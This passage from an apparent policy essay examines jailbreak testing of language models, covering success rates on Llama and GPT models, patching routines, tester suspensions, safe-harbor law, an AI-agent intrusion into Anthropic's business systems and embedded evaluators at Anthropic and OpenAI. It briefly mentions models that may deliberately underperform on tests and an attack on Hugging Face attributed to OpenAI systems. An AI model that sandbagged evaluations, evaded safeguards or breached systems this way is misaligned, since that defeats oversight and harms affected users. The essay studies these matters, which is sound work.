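Llama 3 was far more likely to answer a forbidden question asked plainly than one with a famous jailbreak added. Meta's newer models had apparently become good at recognizing jailbreaks, which is a different skill from recognizing harmful questions. Chu and colleagues similarly suggest that the Llama models may detect the unusual features of a jailbreak as well as the harmful request.

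The figures for direct questions look worse than they are because many of the forbidden questions were about political campaigning. The eight models in the study answered those 86% of the time on average, but fewer people would worry about them than about questions on terrorism, which the models answered 8% of the time. The contrast with the handwritten jailbreaks still remains. A developer that reported only how Llama 3 responded to famous jailbreaks could claim that attackers succeed about 1% of the time, when the strongest method in the same study succeeded 88% of the time.

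Llama 3.1 resisted the strongest method better than its predecessors, so some of the progress went beyond famous examples. However, the success rate of the four automated methods fell only about five points over two generations.

These percentages are all somewhat rough, because other models judged whether each answer counted as a success. Takemoto used a judge that gave one yes-or-no verdict. Chu and colleagues checked a judge of this kind against human reviewers and found it was right only 67% of the time. Their own judge, which answered three separate questions about each response, was right 95% of the time. A poor judge probably matters less for comparisons between versions, as long as it makes the same kinds of mistakes each time.

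### Measuring effort instead of success

A success rate can also stay high while attacks become harder. Suppose an automated method succeeds on one attempt in five, and a developer's improvements cut this to one in ten. An attacker now needs ten attempts on average instead of five, but the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts falls only from 99.6% to 93%. A reader could easily dismiss that as no real change. Developers might have made some progress of this kind even though Takemoto's success rate held steady at 80%.

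Measuring how much work each success takes is more informative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, the developer pays skilled people to try to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests and records how many requests each person has completed after each hour. It adds time for every account suspension the person would have received, because a real attacker would have to open a new account. The developer then estimates whether getting past the safeguards would take an attacker more time than the answers would save.

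Safeguards that everyone eventually beats can still be worth having if beating them takes a lot of time. If testers needed two hours to get each answer last year and forty hours this year, their success rate would be 100% in both years, but many amateurs would now give up or use an ordinary search engine.

GAO's covert test and Rivasseau's jailbreak show that determined people could still get past the safeguards of leading products in 2026, but neither shows whether doing so takes more effort than it did in 2023. GAO's 12-hour limit covers planning an attack as well as getting past the safeguards, and there is no earlier run of the test to compare with.

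### From one report to a general repair

A tester might tell a pharmacy chain that its AI assistant will read out a stranger's prescriptions to anyone who claims to be collecting them for a relative. Such reports usually contain one or two examples, which are quick to block. Fixing the whole class of failures takes longer.

The engineers first have to reproduce the problem. They try the reported example 50 times on the current version, and the problem occurs 30 times, which gives them a rate to compare with later. They also find out which safeguard should have prevented it. Perhaps the model has no instruction about relatives, or a filter checks for prescription numbers but not the names of medicines.

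Next they produce variants. The caller might claim to be a neighbor or a nurse, write in Spanish, or spread the claim over several messages. Some variants should come from people who haven't seen the report, because anyone who has will tend to imitate it. The engineers use half the variants to make the repair and keep the other half to test it.

The engineers could then retrain the model to refuse such requests, or train a separate filter to catch them. A sturdier repair in this case is to have the prescription database check whether the customer has permission before it releases anything. The assistant can't reveal data it never receives, however someone prompts it. The guard that Wu and colleagues built for email assistants relied on a similar idea. Restricting access to data doesn't work for dangerous general knowledge that a model has already learned, so developers who want to stop jailbreaks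 have to rely much more on training and filters.

After the repair, the engineers test the variants they withheld. If the original example now works 0 times in 50 but the withheld variants still work a third of the time, the engineers have made only a narrow fix.

Engineers also need to check whether a repair has caused new problems. Retraining a model to refuse one thing can change how it responds to others, so they rerun the examples behind every earlier repair. They also test harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a father asking about his own child's antibiotics, to see whether the assistant has become too cautious. If a service gets ten million harmless requests a day and 100 harmful ones of a certain kind, a filter that catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks just one harmless request in a thousand will still block about 10,000 harmless requests a day. Roughly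 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

A developer may prefer a narrow fix partly because it rarely gets in the way of innocent users, while a broader fix might, and those users complain too.

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer fixes reported vulnerabilities through a routine called vulnerability patching. The developer collects jailbreaks from its own output filters, the internet and a bounty program, and may also buy them on black markets. It adds them to the training data for the model and the filters, and updates both every 24 hours. The developer therefore uses an outsider's report to make repairs even if it never replies to the outsider.

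The routine is hard to test. A criminal with a jailbreak that works on any request would probably need only a few answers a day, and the next update might then block it. A tester with the same jailbreak could get through the entire list of harmful requests in an afternoon, before any update, which would make the routine look useless. The developer therefore also runs an update whenever a tester has obtained three answers. Good jailbreaks may be too rare to show how well the updates work, so the developer can edit each one into several variants, give them to different testers, and see how far each tester gets before an update blocks the jailbreak.

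The developer doesn't train on the testers' requests in any other way. If it did, the safeguards might become very good at stopping those particular testers, and the test would overstate how well they stop anyone else. Companies face the same risk when they let outsiders test their products repeatedly.

Clymer and colleagues are only proposing daily updates, which would be demanding for a large model. A developer can probably replace a filter that fast, but it would have only hours to check a retrained model for new problems. The routine also starts only once the developer knows about the jailbreak. Rivasseau spent weeks trying to get a report to the right people at Anthropic, and a 24-hour update would save little time after a delay like that. With models that people download, such as Meta's Llama, the repair reaches only those who install the new version.

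Some evidence suggests that a repair can cover more than the reported examples. Chu and colleagues tested eight external defenses, including filters. One small filter stopped the handwritten jailbreaks and nearly all of the automated methods that start from handwritten ones, apparently because the resulting prompts follow similar patterns. Two methods that start from scratch still succeeded 55% and 59% of the time against it. With all eight defenses running together, the strongest method overall, which had averaged an 85% success rate, never succeeded, but another still succeeded about a third of the time. A repair based on public jailbreaks may therefore stop similar attacks but miss unrelated ones.

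### How much credit can outside tests take?

Face analysis is the clearest case. Two of the companies cited the study, the repairs followed within months, and two companies that weren't in the original test had much higher error rates on the same portraits. All five had access to general progress in machine learning, so it can't easily explain the difference. The study may have worked by adding urgency to an improvement the companies already knew how to make. Microsoft's repair consisted largely of better data, which it could have collected earlier.

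For language models, the case that outside jailbreaks led to safety gains is stronger for narrow gains than for broad ones. Famous jailbreaks worked less often on a later version of GPT-3.5, while an automated method kept working. We would expect this if the developer had trained on public examples, and better models alone would not easily explain it. Llama 3.1's greater resistance to the strongest method is a broader gain, but Meta's own research could explain it just as well as outside reports could.

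A more capable model can acquire a weakness its predecessor lacked. Chu and colleagues found that one way of disguising a question succeeded more than three quarters of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but at most 21% of the time on six other models. They attributed the difference to ability, because the weaker models couldn't understand the disguised question. So a worse test result for a new version doesn't necessarily mean that the developer neglected safety.

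Testers could separate these influences better by publishing one set of attacks and withholding two others, one containing variants of the published attacks and the other containing unrelated attacks. Suppose that a year later the success rate has fallen by 40 percentage points on the published set, 25 on the variants and 10 on the unrelated attacks. The 10 points are a rough estimate of general progress. The success rate on the variants fell by a further 15 points, which suggests a repair that reached beyond the published examples, and the last 15 points apply only to the examples themselves. This method would still underestimate the test's full effect if publication had led the developer to improve its safeguards generally, and only a comparison with similar companies that nobody had tested could reveal that.

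## How does unsolicited testing affect relations between testers and developers?

Unsolicited testing always requires access to the product, and the developer controls that access. Anyone can study a search engine without signing in, and much of what happens on a social network is public. Most prominent AI products, however, require an account, and usually only the user and the company see the answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives AI developers more control over who studies them than earlier technology companies had.

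Several developers have suspended people who were testing in the public interest, and at least one widened its legal protection for testers after researchers criticized it. The evidence consists of individual cases, mostly told by one side, so it can't show how testing usually affects a tester's later access.

### Why a good-faith test looks like abuse

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot will write blackmail letters. The student opens an ordinary account, asks in 40 different ways over an evening, is refused 36 times and saves the four letters the chatbot writes. A blackmailer would open the same kind of account and ask much the same things. The company's logs show a user who kept trying after being refused, with no sign that the student plans to write to the company next week.

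The student has also broken the developer's usage policy, which says what people may not ask its products to do, and therefore its terms of service. The company may then close the account or even sue. The policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed generally made no exception for people testing the safeguards.

Reviewing flagged accounts by hand would be of limited help because good-faith testers are rare. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month, 50 of them belong to good-faith testers, and its reviewers sort accounts correctly 90% of the time. They will recognize 45 of the testers but also mistake 995 of the other 9,950 users for testers, so about 96% of the accounts they spare will belong to users who aren't testers.

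A suspended account is weak evidence that a developer is hostile to the tester. During GAO's covert test, companies suspended auditors' accounts without knowing who the users were, and this was a safeguard working as intended. Retaliation is more plausible when a suspension follows a critical article, but the tester still can't rule out coincidence if the company gives no reason.

### The record of suspensions

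Longpre and 22 colleagues say they know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended people doing public-interest research. They say Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often, while OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They withhold most of the details to protect the people involved and don't give a count. Their account shows that suspensions had happened at all four companies by early 2024, but not how common they were or how many were automatic.

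The paper describes one case in which an artist's tests suggested that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. The artist, Reid Southen, published the findings with Gary Marcus and is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly a complaint from someone directly involved.

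Midjourney also changed its terms to warn that if people knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a way to deter research. The clause doesn't mention research, but someone who tests whether a product copies protected images has to try to produce some, so a cautious tester could reasonably feel threatened.

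Tim Boucher, a researcher in online trust and safety, describes giving up unsolicited testing. Boucher found that a major image generator would reliably produce nude images that its rules prohibited, and that people could misuse this to make fake nudes of real individuals. The company had no disclosure policy, bug bounty or private contact for such reports, so Boucher published the finding. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it. The company then suspended Boucher's account without explanation or chance of appeal. A second journalist soon found that the problem was still there.

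Boucher did not open another account to check whether the weakness had been fixed, fearing that getting around the suspension could break the law, and became extremely reluctant to do similar tests on other products. This is a single testimony, written to persuade the US Copyright Office to protect such research. Boucher infers the reason for the suspension from its timing. The testimony doesn't name the company, so the company's side is missing. If the testimony is accurate, the company suspended a critic, which did not fix the weakness, and lost a tester who could easily have rerun the original test.

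Other researchers seem to have adapted rather than stopped. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard of people who waited to see what happened to others before starting, chose milder topics, or told only close contacts what they had found. Much of the research that Longpre and colleagues knew of focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama. Testers can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta can't cut off their access by closing an account.

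The researchers acknowledge that these discussions left out people who had been deterred from safety research, so they may understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Either way, enforcement may affect which weaknesses become public, so a product with few published weaknesses may be unusually safe, or its developer may be quicker to suspend the people who look for them.

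### What the law allows

In the United States, a tester who breaks the terms of service has broken a contract. The usual penalty is losing the account, though the developer can also sue.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, adds a more serious risk. It lets companies sue people who enter a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. A jailbreak may not do either, since the tester types into a text box the company offers to the public. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This makes it harder to treat every breach of a company's rules as hacking, but Longpre and colleagues note that the law remains complicated for attacks on AI models.

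OpenAI's dispute with *The New York Times* has been cited as evidence that testers face legal risk. When the newspaper sued over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large opponent, which is quite different from suing an independent tester. Still, that difference might not reassure a doctoral student without a lawyer.

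Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Copyright also protects software, so testers worry that a court might treat a filter or an account ban as such a measure. Violators can be sued, and they can face criminal charges if they act willfully and for financial gain.

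The Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and security researchers already had one. In the review that ended in 2024, researchers asked for an exemption that would also cover tests of generative AI for problems such as bias. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that supports security research, wanted the exemption to cover discrimination and harmful content too. Boucher wrote to support that proposal.

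In October 2024 the Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who decides, did not grant it. The Office accepted that the research might be important, but it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms and that an exemption wouldn't solve them. Boucher's experience partly supports this view. An exemption might have made Boucher less afraid to open a second account, but the company could have closed that one too.

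The Department of Justice went further to protect testers in 2022, when it announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. However, the policy defines this research as the search for security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias. It also doesn't stop a company from suing a tester.

### What a safe harbor promises

Because the law only partly protects researchers, they have asked developers to provide the remaining protection. In March 2024, some of the researchers behind the safe harbor paper published an open letter asking for two kinds of safe harbor, one legal and one technical. They introduced it in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party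 AI Research* (2025).

A legal safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue testers who follow its disclosure policy. In the version Longpre and colleagues drafted, the developer also agrees to treat the testers' work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to make no claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a tester, the developer will make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

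A technical safe harbor protects the tester's account. The developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, even when the findings go against its interests. It also offers a transparent appeal and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. The student testing for blackmail letters would need this as well as a legal safe harbor, which would prevent a lawsuit, but the company could still close the account after the tenth question.

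In return, testers promise to test only the systems that the policy covers, report what they find promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not harm users or disrupt the service. If they come across other people's data, they have to stop, report it at once and delete any copies.

A tester's protection depends largely on who decides whether the tester kept these promises. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A company with that power can withdraw protection from a tester whose finding embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues wanted testers to be able to justify their conduct in court instead.

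They also compared the policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024.

| Developer | Safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives a reason for enforcement | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
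| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

The partial safe harbors differed a good deal. Meta's and Anthropic's covered only conventional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to an account. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its API if testers reported the results properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI's safe harbor was the broadest, covering "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the limits of both were unclear.

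Eleven months after the letter, the Stanford HAI brief still concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same researchers wrote it, so it isn't an independent check. It also noted that many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but had kept the promise unevenly.

The table is too old for testers to use in judging what is safe in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced public bounties, but both exclude jailbreaks, so neither is a safe harbor for every kind of good-faith test. Testers have to check whether each developer's current rules cover their particular experiment.

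Some of the newer protection is available only to people who apply for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an expanded Cyber Verification Program, launched on October 6, that gives approved security professionals access to the company's most capable models with less blocking. Applicants choose among three levels of access to suit their work. This partly solves the problem a technical safe harbor is meant to address, since approved users are less likely to trigger a filter. But someone who wants to test Claude for political bias or bad medical advice may not qualify, because the program is for security professionals.

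### The developers' case for enforcement

Developers have good reason not to trust everyone who claims to be a researcher. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive testing. The extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties could have told a similar story. If claiming to do research were enough to avoid suspension, criminals would learn to claim it too.

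Supporters of safe harbors reply that the protection depends on how people behave, so an attacker who steals data or never reports a weakness can still be sued or prosecuted. I find this convincing for the legal safe harbor, because a developer gives up little if it can still sue real attackers. I find it less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because a developer that leaves an account open while it waits to see how the user behaves also gives an attacker more time.

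To address this difficulty, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public research program could vouch for testers in advance. Each organization's researchers would use access keys that the developer could trace, and the organization would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. However, Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

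Alternatively, the developer could suspend accounts as usual and restore those of genuine testers after a quick appeal. This seems the better default for people who belong to no institution. A genuine tester might lose a few days of work, but a criminal would have to submit records and a verifiable identity to appeal. The developer wouldn't have to recognize testers from their prompts alone, and there would be a record if it rejected a critic's appeal.

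Appeals would also interfere less with the test than exempting the tester's account from filters and suspensions. An exempt tester can study the model more freely but no longer sees the product that the public uses. A tester who wants to measure how well suspensions slow down attackers has to let the developer suspend the account, record when it happened, and get the account back afterwards.

Developers can also argue that testing endangers other people's privacy. This argument is strong when a tester breaks into a database or takes over another person's assistant, but much weaker for most jailbreaks, in which testers read answers to their own questions. A rule against accessing other users' data would protect privacy without banning the student's blackmail test.

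A developer can promise not to sue testers, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. In some places, generating certain images is illegal even for testers. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give clear guidance on such cases and to create legal protection where appropriate.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a disagreement about testing rules became public. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents had entered through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, as described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached pay details, job offers,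 meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that some customers' contact and account details were exposed. But Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws.

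These accounts of what the agents reached are largely compatible. Salaries and private messages are sensitive, and model weights would have been far more valuable to a rival or a foreign government. The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly.

Even the headline figure of 12 hours depends on whether earlier failed attempts count. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. If so, the successful attack could still have taken less than 12 hours, but that figure would understate the total effort. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

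According to Abdullahi, Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research and, according to Chowdhary, that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Chowdhary describes the test as part of an authorized disclosure program, but the two sides disagree about whether it was authorized. A bounty authorizes only testing that its rules allow, so if Anthropic is right, at least some of Cathedral's work was unsolicited.

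Deciding who is right would require knowing how many records the agents opened, to judge whether Cathedral stopped early enough, and the exact rule, to see what Anthropic thought it had authorized. A tester may need to look at some data to prove that it is accessible, but rarely needs to read much of it. Limits on how much testers read matter more when they use AI agents, because an agent can open thousands of files before a person notices.

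Both sides also had reasons to present the facts selectively. Cathedral sells security and has raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation, so an alarming result is good advertising. Anthropic wants customers to believe their data is safe. An unnamed Trump administration official told *The Washington Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind, which gave the finding political weight before anyone had settled the details.

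Anthropic can promise not to sue people who test its systems, but it can't make that promise on behalf of its software suppliers. A tester who moves from Anthropic's systems to a supplier's may lose protection without noticing. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, said connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

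Cathedral tested a company's systems rather than a model, so the case is not evidence of how easily Claude can be jailbroken. It is still somewhat relevant to trust, because jailbreak testers and Cathedral both need to know what a developer permits, and developers need confidence that testers will stop at the agreed limit. However, Cathedral reached other people's private information, which most jailbreak testers never do. A developer that cited this case to justify suspending someone for testing a model's refusals would be treating two very different risks as the same.

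### Does criticism close doors or open them?

Unrequested criticism may make developers defensive. Boucher and the artist who tested Midjourney both lost access after exposing a problem. Longpre and colleagues also report that researchers have a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI improves an applicant's chances of joining its programs, while some applicants never hear back. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

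Criticism may instead lead developers to create formal channels, because reports are easier to manage than surprises. The clearest support is that OpenAI extended its safe harbor to model safety research after seeing an early draft of the researchers' paper. This account comes from the researchers, but it is plausible because the new wording matched what they were asking for. The change also protected people uninvolved in the paper. It would count as a change in practice if OpenAI has kept it.

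Other examples are harder to interpret. IBM and Microsoft openly cited Buolamwini and Gebru's study, which suggests that public criticism need not end in hostility, but the case is unusual because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. The companies that paid Aonan Guan treated him well but published no advisories to inform their customers. The Next Web blames this partly on the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents.

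The two expectations are also compatible. A developer could open a program for approved testers and keep suspending other testers, so the number of programs would grow even as independent critics lost access. GAO's experience shows how much a tester's standing can matter. According to Stanford HAI, the developers' policies in early 2025 didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to study threats to national security. GAO studied much the same question in 2026 without asking permission, and the companies responded with written comments, whereas a hobbyist who did the same might have lost an account.

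The evidence about testers who later gained or lost access is therefore only anecdotal. It also leans towards conflict, because suspensions are more likely to be reported than accounts that stay open. Researchers could get better evidence by following testers for a year and comparing those who published critical findings with similar testers who did not. If developers suspended 15% of the first group and 5% of the second, a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need the developers' reasons for each suspension, because critics may send more forbidden prompts than other testers and be suspended for that rather than for their criticism.

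## What can invited testing do that unsolicited testing cannot, and the reverse?

Invited testers don't have to worry that the developer will close their accounts halfway through. They can often study a model before its release, with its safeguards switched off, and question the people who built it. In exchange, they sign agreements that limit what they may publish. Unsolicited testers have only the access any customer has, but they can publish their findings without anyone's approval.

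The two kinds of testing therefore have complementary strengths. Invited testers have found a serious weakness that a developer says it fixed within one business day, and have examined models the public couldn't access. Outsiders have exposed an episode that a developer's leaders had reportedly known about for weeks without telling anyone.

### Access before release

OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. OpenAI's staff choose the initial topics, pick experts to match, and decide which version of the model those experts can use. The red teamers record each finding in a set format, usually with a risk rating. OpenAI then decides whether the behavior breaks an existing policy or requires a new one.

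Some findings led to fixes before release. Red teamers discovered a category of requests that got sexual images past DALL-E's defenses, and OpenAI strengthened those defenses. While testing GPT-4o, a model that can speak, red teamers noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI used their recordings to build safeguards and a test that detects any departure from the approved voices.

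The test may be worth more than the repair, because if OpenAI runs it on every later version, the red team's finding has changed the company's practice, and OpenAI will notice if the old problem returns in a new model. OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3, using red teamers' prompts as the starting point for automated tests. But OpenAI's own staff chose these successes, so they can't show how often a red team's finding led to nothing.

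Ahmad and colleagues also compare the kinds of access a red team can have. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can do, but the results may be obsolete by the time of release. A nearly finished product is closer to what people will use, though it may still lack account suspensions and monitoring. They argue that only the released product fully represents how safe it is for customers, but testing at that stage has the disadvantage that customers are already using it. Unsolicited testers nearly always have this last kind of access, so OpenAI's own account supports testing after release as well as before.

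Invited testers can also get deeper access to the system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that some organizations tested GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. Others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming on a test.

Some experiments are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the experiment. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Few unsolicited testers who reported jailbreaks or leaks got an explanation like that.

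Invited testers can start before release, but they may not get much time. In 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR said it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have improved the models' performance, so its results may have understated their capabilities. An unsolicited tester starts later but can keep testing for as long as the product stays online.

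### Fixes after government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, and the government later added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, as Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Anthropic gave CAISI released and unreleased models and detailed documentation of known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. The testers found that fairly simple tricks could bypass those mechanisms. Anthropic says it has patched the weaknesses.

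CAISI also found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is the clearest documented case of invited testers finding something that no outsider is known to have reported.

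OpenAI took about two months to repair the traffic leak that McDonald and Bar Or reported in 2025, and outsiders saw no repair of prompt injection in the four months after Preamble's email in 2022. An invitation probably helps a tester get a faster repair, because government scientists have a known contact and the developer has already agreed to listen. From May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, with tools unavailable to the public, so it could test each repair in the next round.

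However, a flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's session is more urgent than a partial leak of conversation topics, and it may have been easier to fix. The accounts also come from different people. Developers write about government tests that ended well, while unsolicited testers have good reason to write about being ignored. A fair comparison would need every report of both kinds that one developer received, matched by severity.

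The repairs are also hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic may have made only a narrow fix, and a tester who doesn't know the details can't rerun the attack, though CAISI can do so as long as Anthropic keeps giving it access.

### What embedded assessors may publish

In the fall of 2026, developers began to let outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had usually seen models shortly before release, but a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo argues that no test of the final version could have caught that summer's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the behavior of the OpenAI systems responsible arose much earlier in development.

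Anthropic went furthest, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026. Six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

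METR published two results three weeks later. The first examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

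The second result shows that an invited assessor can publicly disagree with its host. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had used a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, so an outsider with a chatbot account could hardly have made this argument.

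OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The terms are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor and host | What the assessor can examine | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and unpublished data, with six staff on site | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions |
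| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
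| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI redacts confidential information first; its own researchers are the main audience |

The restriction on what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees matters because employees often know where the problems are. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

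Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about such models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report. Transluce can't force the committee to act, but the committee could press for changes even where the public never learns of the problem.

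OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, as saying that the company had overpromised and wanted to quietly walk it back. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

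Earlier contracts were stricter in some ways. In 2025, OpenAI published contract excerpts that required its assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and classified results from unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt made an exception for noncommercial research on the publicly available version, so an invited researcher could sometimes publish as freely as an outsider.

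Payment can also affect assessors' independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. But a paid assessor may still hope for another invitation, and the trial of environmental audits suggests that it matters who pays. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership to build capacity for evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

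Arrangements like these will soon become more common. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline follows from a voluntary accord they signed in September. An auditor hired by the company is an invited tester, so how much the public learns will depend on terms like those that already differ so much between Anthropic and OpenAI.

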